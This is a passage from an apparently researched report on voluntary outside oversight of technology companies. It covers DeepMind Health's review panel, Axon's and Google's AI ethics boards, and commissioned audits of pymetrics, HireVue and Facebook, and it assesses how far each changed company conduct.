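| Consider effects on staffing, performance management and lawsuits | Streams was no different from existing systems that record times | Streams was not designed for the first two; logs available for lawsuits | Not done |

The panel's assessment of the company's security was more favourable than the table's. It wrote that DeepMind Health had "now dealt with these issues" and that it saw no need for another audit that year. But the company's own account, printed directly above that sentence, listed three items as still only planned. DeepMind had limited the rate of login requests but not of other requests, it had not started wiping sensitive data from memory, and it could not drop an outdated cipher until someone else changed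 a piece of open-source software. None of this was dangerous, and skipping a second audit was a defensible way to save money. Still, the panel was wrong to say the issues had been dealt with, and it existed to check claims of that kind.

The panel deserves little credit for DeepMind publishing its contracts. DeepMind was doing so before the panel's first report appeared, and the panel had commended it for that. At most, the panel got DeepMind to commit to continuing the practice.

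The redesign of the ambiguous button, though small, is the best example of a change the panel brought about. The panel chose the consultancy, the consultancy identified the button as a problem, and DeepMind replaced it with a choice of three responses, one of which keeps the alert in the inbox until someone has dealt with it. No newspaper or regulator was asking for that change. The security fixes have a similar history, although a competent company would probably have found some of those faults by itself. DeepMind Health also wrote in its reply that it had met many of the medical royal colleges in response to the reviewers' earlier comments.

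The panel's effect on public engagement is harder to establish. The panel thought no other part of the company's work had changed so radically. From August 2017 DeepMind Health paid the polling firm Ipsos MORI and two others to run interviews, focus groups and workshops, and in January 2018 it held a day-long summit to draw up a set of public values. Huppert claims that patient involvement and the work on clinical evidence were both "transformed as a result" of the panel. But in 2016 the company had hired Rosamund Snow, the patient editor of the *BMJ*, to advise it on patient involvement. The programme also began a month after both the panel's report and the ICO's ruling. On the day of the ruling DeepMind had already admitted that it had thought of its work as technology for clinicians, had neglected patients and the public, and had to do better. The panel probably influenced the form of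 the programme and may have made it larger, but a company in that much trouble would have done something similar without being told.

The second report also made criticisms that required a close look at the patient group. DeepMind Health paid its members in Marks & Spencer vouchers instead of cash, which the panel thought was hardest on the poorest, and the group had too few people from ethnic minorities and disadvantaged backgrounds. The patients felt valued but weren't always sure of their role.

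The one clear failure was DeepMind's link with Google, which mattered more than everything else in the table combined. In 2017 the panel had treated it mainly as a communication problem. It thought the public wrongly feared that Google had the data, and that DeepMind needed to explain itself better. A year later DeepMind still had not done so, and the panel had begun to ask whether the fear might be reasonable.

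### The concerns of 2018

For its second report, the panel wrote 12 principles for health technology companies, on matters such as privacy, competition, reasonable profit and staff who want to raise concerns. DeepMind Health agreed that the panel would judge it against them every year. DeepMind Health completed only one self-assessment, which the panel printed.

The panel's first new concern was that it could not tell the public where DeepMind Health's revenue would eventually come from, since hospitals were paying little or nothing for Streams. It suggested that the company might be learning in Britain in order to earn money abroad, building the brand, drawing hospitals towards Google's cloud storage, or acting out of something like charity. From what the members had seen, the company did not intend to sell data or use it for advertising. They warned that people would suspect a hidden motive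 as long as the company did not explain how it planned to make money.

The panel also found one of DeepMind Health's promises imprecise. The company's website stated that data "will never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its breast-screening project was going to use a Google cloud service. The panel saw nothing sinister in this, since many large companies use the same service for its security, but it asked the company to explain in simple language what "never be connected" meant.

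The fear about monopoly was that hospitals would become so dependent on DeepMind's systems that they could not leave, even if the price rose or the quality fell. Powles and Hodson had raised a similar concern the year before, quoting 2016 talks in which Suleyman described an infrastructure for the whole health service, with a single underlying record for each patient. The panel was fairly reassured. DeepMind Health had adopted an open standard that lets other firms' software read the same data, and it planned to build Streams in modules that a hospital could swap for a rival's. Moorfields, the eye hospital that supplied scans for research, kept control of the cleaned-up data and could end DeepMind's access to it.

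On the last concern, which Huppert had raised with Suleyman, the panel recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owner, even where the law did not require them. It also asked the company to specify what data could ever pass to the rest of Alphabet.

The company replied in June. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas when they were further along. He pointed out that its contracts allowed it to use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions, and he promised to keep publishing those contracts. He did not say what would happen if Alphabet overruled him.

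### The move to Google

DeepMind announced on 13 November 2018 that it was handing control of its health unit to Google. The Streams team became part of a new business, Google Health, while research such as the work on eye scans stayed with DeepMind. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, the company said it was dropping the panel, at least in its existing form, because Streams was going international and a panel focused on Britain was "unlikely to be the right structure". That would be a fair reason for adding members from other countries, but it is a poor one for having no panel at all, which is what followed. Huppert notes that neither Google Health nor DeepMind has used an equivalent arrangement.

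Critics complained that DeepMind was breaking its promise to keep patient data away from Google. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the contracts and their restrictions on patient data remained in force (*Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears*). This was a good answer as far as it went, because the hospitals did have a say. Yeovil declined to move its contract to Google after finding that it did not need Streams for the time being, according to a later update to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018). The ICO told the hospitals that stayed to get their legal paperwork in order and to reduce the risks with audits or similar checks in addition to the contract.

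The promises written into contracts survived the change of owner, but DeepMind's voluntary ones held up less well. Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its health service contracts. Having a panel and publishing contracts both went beyond what the law required, and the panel had worried in June about what would happen to such steps.

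Google talked in 2018 about restructuring the panel but then decided to do without one, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which summarises an April 2019 *Wall Street Journal* story. Members had reportedly questioned how much information they could get, how much power their recommendations had and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Google also cancelled its new AI ethics council in April 2019.

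This account is less positive than what the panel had published, which thanked the company for its openness, and it seems to conflict with DeepMind Health's claim that access was "unrestricted". The accounts may both be true if the information the members lacked was about Alphabet. But Engadget got the story second-hand and names no members, so we can't tell how many of them felt this way or which documents they had failed to get.

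### Huppert's verdict, and the press

Huppert, whose term as chair had ended in 2018, later called the panel "a mixed bag" and an excellent experiment. He is sure that it improved how DeepMind Health operated, and he thinks some of the improvements have lasted in the units that succeeded it. He concedes that the panel did not demonstrate trustworthiness, though he believes it went some way towards it.

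He blames the press first. He argues that journalists are used to independent reports that a company has cleaned up before release. When they found criticism in the panel's reports, they therefore assumed that much more was being hidden, though the panel had shown them everything.

The coverage partly supports him. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017) led with the warning that fears about Google could undermine the company's work, and left out the security review, the most favourable part of the report. ITPro mentioned the security review but listed only the minor faults, leaving out the testers' praise. In 2018 the headlines were about money. Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'* (2018) is typical, and Bloomberg had the same focus.

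But none of these reporters hinted at a hidden scandal. Digital Health quoted the panel's view that DeepMind did not share data with Google and, in 2018, that it had no secret profit motive. ITPro reported that the panel had found no breach of contract. Kwon wrote in *Google's DeepMind, UK's NHS Criticized for Sharing Data* that only the health service had broken the law. The experts whose comments the Science Media Centre collected in 2017 were more favourable. Nicola Perrin of Understanding Patient Data, which promotes public discussion of health records, said the panel had worked hard to show its independence and had not been afraid to ask critical questions.

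Several publications also got the order of events wrong, a more damaging mistake because it made a precaution look like damage control. DeepMind had announced the panel in February 2016, two months before the *New Scientist* story. Yet Science|Business reported that the company had set the panel up to defuse the controversy over the records, ITPro wrote that it had commissioned the report after the ICO's investigation, and Silicon UK and Research Professional News described the panel as a response to the affair.

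That fits Huppert's second explanation, that the panel did not last long enough and was not well known enough for people to get used to consulting it. It published two reports in two and a half years. He also points to two problems with how DeepMind set up the panel, the choice of members and their exclusion from Alphabet's secrets.

These are all good reasons, but Huppert does not mention the panel's own handling of the Royal Free affair, which probably did as much harm. In its first report the panel called the use of the hospital's data the most important question it faced, and promised to return to it once the ICO had ruled. In 2018 it reprinted DeepMind's apology and noted that the ICO agreed with the panel's lawyers. It never publicly explained why DeepMind had wanted the records of 1.6 million people, or who at the company had thought it acceptable to take them without telling anyone.

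## Company ethics boards at Axon and Google

Axon Enterprise, an American company, set up an ethics board of outsiders in April 2018, two months before the DeepMind Health panel published its second and last report. Axon makes the Taser, a weapon that subdues people with an electric shock, and is the largest producer of police body cameras in the United States. Google followed in March 2019 with an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it cancelled nine days later. Neither body could stop a product. Axon's board lasted four years and changed several of the company's decisions, so it provides most of the evidence on what advisers can achieve without a veto.

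### The terms of Axon's board

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board to get advice on the ethics of new AI products for policing. The members were "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon picked the first members after consulting a few of them. Those members then suggested further candidates, whom the existing board ratified, so the members had more say over recruitment than DeepMind's reviewers ever had. By June 2019 the board had eleven members from fields such as computer science, privacy law and law enforcement. One was Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

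Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited to join its ethics board refused. In the month the board began, more than 40 campaign groups wrote to ask it to declare live face recognition on body cameras unethical under any conditions, and to put people from heavily policed neighbourhoods at the centre of its work. A year later the board conceded that it was not as diverse as it should be, though it had "at least one member from affected communities".

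Axon offered board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, much more than DeepMind had agreed to pay its reviewers. Some refused the money or gave it away. Axon also paid $20,000 towards the costs of the Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at New York University's law school, which drafted the agendas and helped prepare the report. The project's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

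Axon promised in writing to explain the logic of its algorithms, describe the data it had trained them on and list every input they used. It also promised to discuss with the board any product that raised ethical concerns before launching it. The members reported that Axon had answered every request for information. At first, the company's presentations took up so much of the meetings that the members had little time to talk to each other. Axon then began sending briefings in advance, often as short videos. One board member also served as an ombudsperson, whom Axon's employees could approach with worries about a product.

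In return, members signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They could criticise Axon and discuss anything it had made public, but not products still in development. If Axon dropped a product before release, they could never discuss it. This applied even if Axon dropped the product on the board's advice, which would be the board's greatest success. Members wrote that their discussions appeared to have changed which products Axon developed, but the public could not verify this.

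Axon promised at the launch to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update. The board itself committed only to issuing reports when it thought it had something of value to say or to update the public on its progress.

### Face recognition, 2019

The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other product. It asked Axon not to develop face matching, which identifies a person by comparing a face with a database. The technology made too many mistakes on a body camera, with a moving lens and poor light, and it made more of them with women, young people and people of colour. The board also refused to endorse any system that police could adapt as they liked, because a force might buy it to find missing children and then use it for something else.

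They reached these conclusions by working through three uses that they expected to be fairly uncontroversial: identifying a driver who has forgotten her licence, finding a missing person, and spotting someone on a most-wanted list. Each was harder to assess than they had expected. The first, for example, might spare drivers a trip to the police station, but the members had no good figures on how often police took drivers there just to check their identity, so they could not tell whether the benefit was large.

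Axon agreed on the day the report came out, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). But in a statement quoted by Complex, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, promised only that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". The campaign groups had asked the company to refuse permanently.

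Axon also gave up little by making the promise. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and the cameras' batteries could not have supported continuous scanning through a shift. The board had persuaded Axon not to start something, which is much easier than persuading a company to stop. Still, a public commitment from the largest firm in the market was worth having.

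A less famous case from 2020 is better evidence of the ethics board's influence, because Axon had already built the feature. It let people send material from social media to the police through a service called Axon Citizen. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos and the safety of people reporting police misconduct. Axon disconnected the feature in response, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

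### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a planned Taser that would attach to a drone or robot and let police fire it from a distance. The board studied the idea for more than a year. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened, and its authors include the nine members who had resigned by then.

Some members of Axon's board thought that certain uses of a Taser drone, such as controlling protests or patrolling the border, deserved no consideration. The board looked only at the use it found most persuasive, which was replacing an officer's gun in a confrontation with an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer in that situation often cannot get close enough to use one and draws a gun instead. A Taser on a drone might save the person's life. The members designed the safest trial they could think of,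 in which a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use and the public would later see the video. A police force would need its legislature's approval to take part, and Axon would disable the drones of any force that misused them.

At the members' request, Axon also paid for a review of whether Tasers reduce the use of force. Only three studies measured cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, officers who received Tasers used force 10% more often overall and did not fire their guns less often, although the use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials. In a British study, the use of force was 23% higher on shifts that included officers with Tasers. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but this was a training exercise and they were in no danger.

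In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even the limited trial. The four in favour thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority doubted that police would follow the safeguards. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. Axon could vet an agency before selling to it, but had little control over whom the agency hired afterwards.

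Companies find it hard to act on advice that depends on changes they can't make. Axon's engineers could build a supervisor's lock, but the problems in American policing were beyond their control. The board's majority was in effect asking the company to shelve the product until someone fixed those problems.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. Less than ten days earlier, a gunman had killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

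The board had voted against a small trial in which police officers would use drones when confronting armed suspects. Smith was now proposing something in some ways worse, drones mounted in school ceilings and guided by the schools' surveillance cameras. The board had discussed this idea briefly but never evaluated it. Members thought it impractical as well as dangerous, since mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone cannot open a door. Axon later suggested cutting holes in the doors so that the drones could get through.

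Axon told the board about its plan for Taser-armed drones shortly before announcing it publicly. Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the members first (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). The members considered the announcement a breach of Axon's written promise to them. Axon had promised the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons of any ethically risky technology it was considering, and a warning just before the press release doesn't meet that promise. Axon had also promised a discussion before *launching* a product, and it could have argued that it hadn't broken that promise because it had launched nothing.

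Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022 because the company had bypassed them. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They had been firm about the trial's safeguards because they were prepared for Axon to go ahead with it against their recommendation.

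Axon paused the project the same day, and Smith said he had meant to "initiate a conversation", according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that he also called it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could hear or address their technical questions. The board had not yet explained its vote to Axon because Smith announced the drones before it could. Friedman asked what the emergency was, since Axon would need a couple of years to produce anything.

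The timing suggests that the resignations triggered the pause, but Axon was under other pressure too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had been campaigning against the drones, and it thanked both its supporters on social media and the departing members (EFF, 2022). Facing that much anger, Axon might have backed down even without the resignations, perhaps a little later.

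### What Axon did next

The pause did not last. By January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers, hoping to make armed drones more acceptable, according to Friedman and colleagues. In April Axon described robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a longer-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the idea but had no product for sale. It had shipped no Taser drones and had pledged never to build lethal ones.

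The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder, proposed that the company abandon the drones and complained that management had not sought meaningful input from its own advisers. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone in place of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed. The company did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

In September 2022 Axon announced that an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council would replace the board. The council merged the board with a group of community advisers that Axon had created in 2021 (TMCnet, 2022). Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council looks at a limited number of early-stage products each year. In September 2023 The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the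 council on Axon's website, and Axon would not let council members give interviews. Axon has since published a year-end report for 2023 and says the council was still meeting in 2024.

The Markup also found that the old board's reports and recommendations were no longer on Axon's website. The first report is still available only because the Policing Project hosts a copy. A panel that expects disputes with its company should keep its reports somewhere the company cannot delete them.

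### Google's council

Google's council grew out of employee protests in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone images with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced a council of eight outsiders to consider hard questions under those principles. These questions included military work and the use of AI by authoritarian states, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019).

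Google never publicly settled what the council would do. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), Walker said at the launch that the council would review the company's projects and report on whether any broke the principles. It would have no veto and no fixed agenda, but its reports "will help keep us honest". Walker's announcement for the company, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), described a more modest plan, in which the council would meet four times that year to offer "diverse perspectives" and Google would publish a report summarising the discussions.

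If Google wrote the report, it would control the only publication it had promised, whereas the council's members could use a report of their own to complain. The Japan Times (2019) reported that the council itself would publish at the end of the year, but press coverage does not settle who would write the report. Google encouraged members to share general lessons in their own work, but it announced no duty to publish and no protection for a member who wanted to publish something unwelcome.

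Google was even vaguer about access. The document it released (Google, 2019) has one paragraph on the council's purpose and four pages of biographies, but contains nothing about internal documents, staff interviews, pay or secrecy. One member, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, recalls in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the council was to spend a whole day at its first meeting testing a face recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. So the members would have seen some confidential material, but apparently only what Google chose to show them.

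The council collapsed because of objections mainly to two of its members, not because of any of this. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which looked tactless so soon after Maven. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had opposed a bill to ban discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity. In an open letter on 1 April, Google employees called her views "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and demanded her removal (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). The day before, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti had declined his seat, saying only that he didn't believe the council was the right forum.

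More than 2,500 people signed the petition against James. On 4 April Google cancelled the whole council, whose members had never met, according to The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019).

In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) argued that a company with so much control over what Americans read should listen to conservatives too. She accused Google of giving in to a mob. Her critics thought that people likely to be harmed by AI systems had a stronger claim to a seat than someone who opposed legal protections for them.

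Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, argued in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that Google might have had an easier time if it had explained its choice of members. Google told Bryson that it wanted forceful critics from a wide range of backgrounds who knew things its own staff did not, and who would change their minds when they learned something new. Bryson published these criteria, but only after the council had ended. Even the members seem to have learned late who their colleagues were, and Bryson admits that she did not look up the list until just before the trouble started.

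### Influence without a veto

A board that cannot forbid anything can still change a product if the company consults it before spending much money or telling anyone else. Axon's board thought early consultation was so important that it recommended it to every other AI board. It worked on face recognition, when Axon was undecided and had months to listen, but failed after the Uvalde school shooting, when the chief executive decided within days. A board with two full meetings a year can't respond that quickly, and Raicu doubted that Google's four meetings would have been enough either.

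Public reports add some pressure, because the company has to answer them. Axon's board asked for a public response in 2019 and got one the same day. In 2022, the board had voted but had only begun to write its report when Smith announced the drones, so nobody outside knew that it had just rejected a much milder version. The members could hardly have published the result themselves, because their secrecy agreements covered unannounced products. After the announcement they were free to discuss what Axon had disclosed, and they did so in the 2023 report.

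A rule allowing the company to overrule the board only after the board's reasons were public would have helped here. It would have delayed Axon by a few weeks on a product that was years away.

Resignation is the strongest sanction such a board has, and the board can use it only once. It damages the company because the company has advertised the members' names as a sign of its good conduct. Axon went ahead with its plan despite its members' pleas, then paused it when nine of them resigned. It helped that they left together and gave their reasons, whereas Acquisti withdrew from Google's council alone and gave little explanation. But the Axon members also gave up what they called an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were planning, and Axon was free to design a successor board less likely to embarrass it. Google's employees, who had no formal role in the council, got a result faster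 than any of the advisers did.

The companies have a better case for keeping boards advisory than their critics tend to allow. Google presented its council as an addition to its internal checks. Bryson, who regretted its loss, insists that nobody meant it to have executive control. Its job was to think differently from Google's own staff. Axon's board admitted that it had neither the time nor the expertise to examine every product. People who meet for a few days a year and do not answer for the consequences are poorly placed to run a company's product line. Engineers may also tell board members more if they don't regard them as judges.

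Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness disagrees, and told MIT Technology Review that an ethics board must have the authority to say no. A veto would have at least delayed Smith's announcement. But a company that grants a veto voluntarily can usually withdraw it, and Google dissolved its entire council. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine who left Axon's board, drew a different lesson and told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". The board had called for regulation of face recognition in its first report, when it was still on good terms with Axon.

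## Audits that companies commissioned and published: pymetrics, HireVue and Facebook

An ethics board gives its opinion on whatever the company brings to it, whereas an auditor is paid to answer a question agreed with the company beforehand. The choice of question can therefore matter as much as the auditor's honesty. Pymetrics and HireVue, two American firms that sell software for screening job applicants, each commissioned an audit in 2020 and published the results. Facebook's civil rights audit, which ran from 2018 to 2020, was much broader. No law required any of the three, though New York City has since made audits of hiring software compulsory.

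### The four-fifths rule

Both hiring audits relied on the four-fifths rule, a test that American regulators issued in 1978. The rule compares the rates at which an employer selects applicants from each racial, ethnic or sex group. If any group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral procedure puts that group at a disadvantage.

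Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a screening test passes 100 men and 82 women. The pass rates are 50% and 41%. Dividing 41 by 50 gives 0.82, so the test satisfies the rule. If only 78 women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the test would have broken the rule.

The rule is only a rough guide. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the regulation, which uses the word "generally" for results both above and below the 80% line, and objects to equating the rule with the legal concept of disparate impact. The rule can also miss a disparity that affects a group defined by two characteristics, such as race and sex. Suppose half the men and half the women in the example are Black and the rest are white, and the test passes 50% of every group except Black women, of whom it passes 32%. The totals for men and women are the same as before, and the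 totals for white and Black applicants are also 100 and 82. The test therefore satisfies the rule on both sex and race, although Black women pass at only 64% of everyone else's rate. A comparison of group rates also cannot explain why the software rejected a particular person, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out.

### The pymetrics contract

Pymetrics asked applicants to play twelve computer games based on psychological studies. A client's best employees played the same games, and pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like them. The company said it tested every model against the four-fifths rule and retrained or abandoned any that failed.

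In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University in Boston to check this. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the audit worked. Four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, though according to a note they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The university team also wrote a report without them, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

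The auditors published the contract, which is unusual. Northeastern University was to receive $104,465 in three instalments, the last due a month before the deadline for the final report. According to the auditors, all the money arrived before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold payment if it disliked the findings. They had considered working unpaid but decided against it because an expectation of free audits would exclude anyone who couldn't afford to do them, much as DeepMind's unpaid panel had found. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, had to promise not to take a job with a competitor of pymetrics.

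Pymetrics had the right to see any publication 30 days in advance. It could have its trade secrets removed, and if the findings were bad, it could start fixing the problems and have the report mention the fixes. It could not make any other changes, and the university kept "full and final editorial control". Either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice, which gave pymetrics little ability to stop a four-month project quickly.

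Under the contract, pymetrics could redact material but had no editorial control. The public version of the auditors' report omits the section on how pymetrics trains its models, with a note explaining that the company asked for the cut and where to find a less detailed account. The contract allowed the auditors to publish but did not require them to. The company had ordered a report for its clients, and the two sides agreed only after the audit to write the joint paper.

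### What the auditors tested at pymetrics

Pymetrics gave the team its source code, internal manuals and eight of the notebooks in which its data scientists build models, including one with all its data. The auditors tried to keep their tests secret and asked the staff only general questions. But the contract had already revealed one test by mentioning the use of training data made up entirely of white men.

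The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to the seven groups that regulators define, and that the models did not use race or sex as an input. They then acted as an employer who wanted a biased model and fed in doctored data about its staff. They could not get a biased model past the fairness test, because the software either corrected the bias or failed to produce an acceptable model.

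The software's one obvious gap was that it let a data scientist release a model without running the fairness test. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

They also checked whether missing data had distorted the fairness test. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median score, and some groups had more gaps than others. Other ways of filling the gaps made no real difference. The model they studied met the four-fifths standard at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, but that result doesn't cover employers who want only the top tenth of applicants.

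The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of exclusions. They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. Pymetrics had been interested in combined groups but worried that it might be sued if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise.

The auditors also did not examine whether the games measured anything that matters in a job, since as computer scientists they felt unqualified to judge this. This was a large omission, because an employer that chose its staff by lottery would normally satisfy the four-fifths rule too. Pymetrics showed the auditors a confidential presentation of studies on this question, and they urged the company to publish the results.

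The auditors reported no fault that pymetrics had to fix, so the case is poor evidence on whether audits change a company's conduct. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) notes that pymetrics had the chance to update its software before facing any sanction, and that the software stayed in use.

### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells video interviews and games that score job applicants. It commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of unfair algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of HireVue's ready-made tests for students and others starting their careers. It leaves out the tests that HireVue builds for individual clients, which may predict things like sales or how long a recruit will stay. The fee is not in the report.

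ORCAA called its method an extended conversation. It interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and asked them how the software might fail and what that would mean for them. It then set out their concerns in a grid and agreed with HireVue on which were most pressing. ORCAA also read HireVue's documents, but its report does not mention any inspection of code like the one at pymetrics.

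ORCAA concluded that the tests "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". For the most serious worry, bias in the scores, its report lists three precautions that HireVue had taken before the audit and three pieces of work still in progress, including a study of accents. ORCAA accepted HireVue's account of how far each step had got without checking it.

The audit seems to have led to one change. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, usually because the candidate had said too little. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, and HireVue traced the difference largely to very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, and the gap closed, but the report does not show whether the candidates did better or worse as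 a result.

The best-known change, HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis, owed less to the audit. Some of HireVue's older models used candidates' facial movements as an input. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's use of facial recognition and secret algorithms (EPIC's *In re HireVue* has the details). According to ORCAA's report, HireVue had begun phasing out the feature before the audit, although it announced the decision on the day it released the report, and the headline of Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) linked the two.

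HireVue's announcement also made the audit sound broader than it was. ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging case, because hard cases teach more, and warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. HireVue's press release (2021) called it "a representative use case". ORCAA's main finding referred to "The assessments", meaning the ready-made tests it had looked at. HireVue replaced "The" with its own name in square brackets, so that the finding seemed to cover all its products.

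HireVue did mention in the same release that the audit concerned early-career hiring, and it made ORCAA's report available with all its caveats. In *Industry leadership*, a post about the results, it also endorsed ORCAA's view that fairness takes continual work and is not a checklist. But anyone who wanted the report had to get it from HireVue. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) shows that ORCAA's own website sent readers there, whereas Wilson's page *Algorithm Audits* has the pymetrics report and contract.

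HireVue has since commissioned and published another audit, Landers Workforce Science's *HireVue IO Psychology Audit* (2021), which covers the psychology behind its tests. The company's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) describes outside audits as routine.

### True answers that mislead

There is no particular reason to doubt what either group of auditors wrote, but a company can choose a claim it already expects to meet and pay an auditor to confirm it, and the public then hears a bigger claim. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics says the company hired Northeastern to make sure its tests "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender". The team had actually confirmed that the code ran a particular check on each model before release. It had not audited the yearly checks on how real applicants fared afterwards, and it could not directly establish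 whether the people in the test data resembled real applicants.

Anyone who believes the bigger claim is making what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", which means taking a part for the whole. But here the company chose the part, though it may not have meant to deceive anyone. Pymetrics picked the standard that its regulators used, as most firms would.

Narrow questions have advantages. Wilson and colleagues attribute their success partly to pymetrics having written down practices that outsiders could test objectively. A handful of computer scientists could not have settled in one summer whether the software was fair in every sense, and pymetrics might have refused to let them try. The contract also gave readers some protection, because pymetrics could share the final report only whole and unedited, and needed permission for most publicity that used the university's name.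 But few people read audit reports, and others soon repeat that a company passed without mentioning the limitations.

One remedy is to let somebody other than the company choose the questions. Facebook came closest to doing that.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

Civil rights groups and some members of Congress had pressed Facebook to accept an audit. In May 2018 it hired Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead one (Ortutay, 2020, *Facebook civil rights audit finds 'serious setbacks' marred progress*). She worked with Megan Cacace of the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. Murphy spent the first six months interviewing more than 100 civil rights organisations. Most of the audit's agenda came from their complaints about issues such as voter suppression and discriminatory advertising.

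At first, Facebook did not promise to publish anything, and its top managers took little part. Pressure from campaigners changed both. The auditors published reports in December 2018, June 2019 and July 2020. The last is *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020).

The audit covered only the United States and the main Facebook app, not Instagram or WhatsApp. Facebook assigned three full-time staff and more than 15 part-time staff to help the auditors, but much of the final report relies on what the company told them, and "Facebook reports" is one of its most common phrases. The auditors could not judge whether Facebook's tools for finding bias in its algorithms worked, partly because the tools were new and partly because the auditors "have not had full access to the full details".

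The auditors also advised Facebook. They helped to write the questions that its product teams would use to spot civil rights problems, and both agreed to keep consulting for the company afterwards. This probably gave them more influence than a report alone would have. It also gave them a reason to stay on good terms with Facebook, though they still criticised it severely.

### Five recommendations and the verdict

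The clearest sign of the auditors' influence is a small change to Facebook's hate speech policy. The policy had an exception for humour, which moderators interpreted in different ways. Facebook removed it at the auditors' request, leaving a narrower exception for satire with a written definition.

They also pressed for rules against interference with the 2020 census. Facebook introduced these in December 2019, after months of work with the auditors, the Census Bureau and civil rights groups, and applied them to everyone, including politicians. In March 2020 it took more than 24 hours to decide that an advertisement from Donald Trump's campaign broke the rules, and it then revised its procedures.

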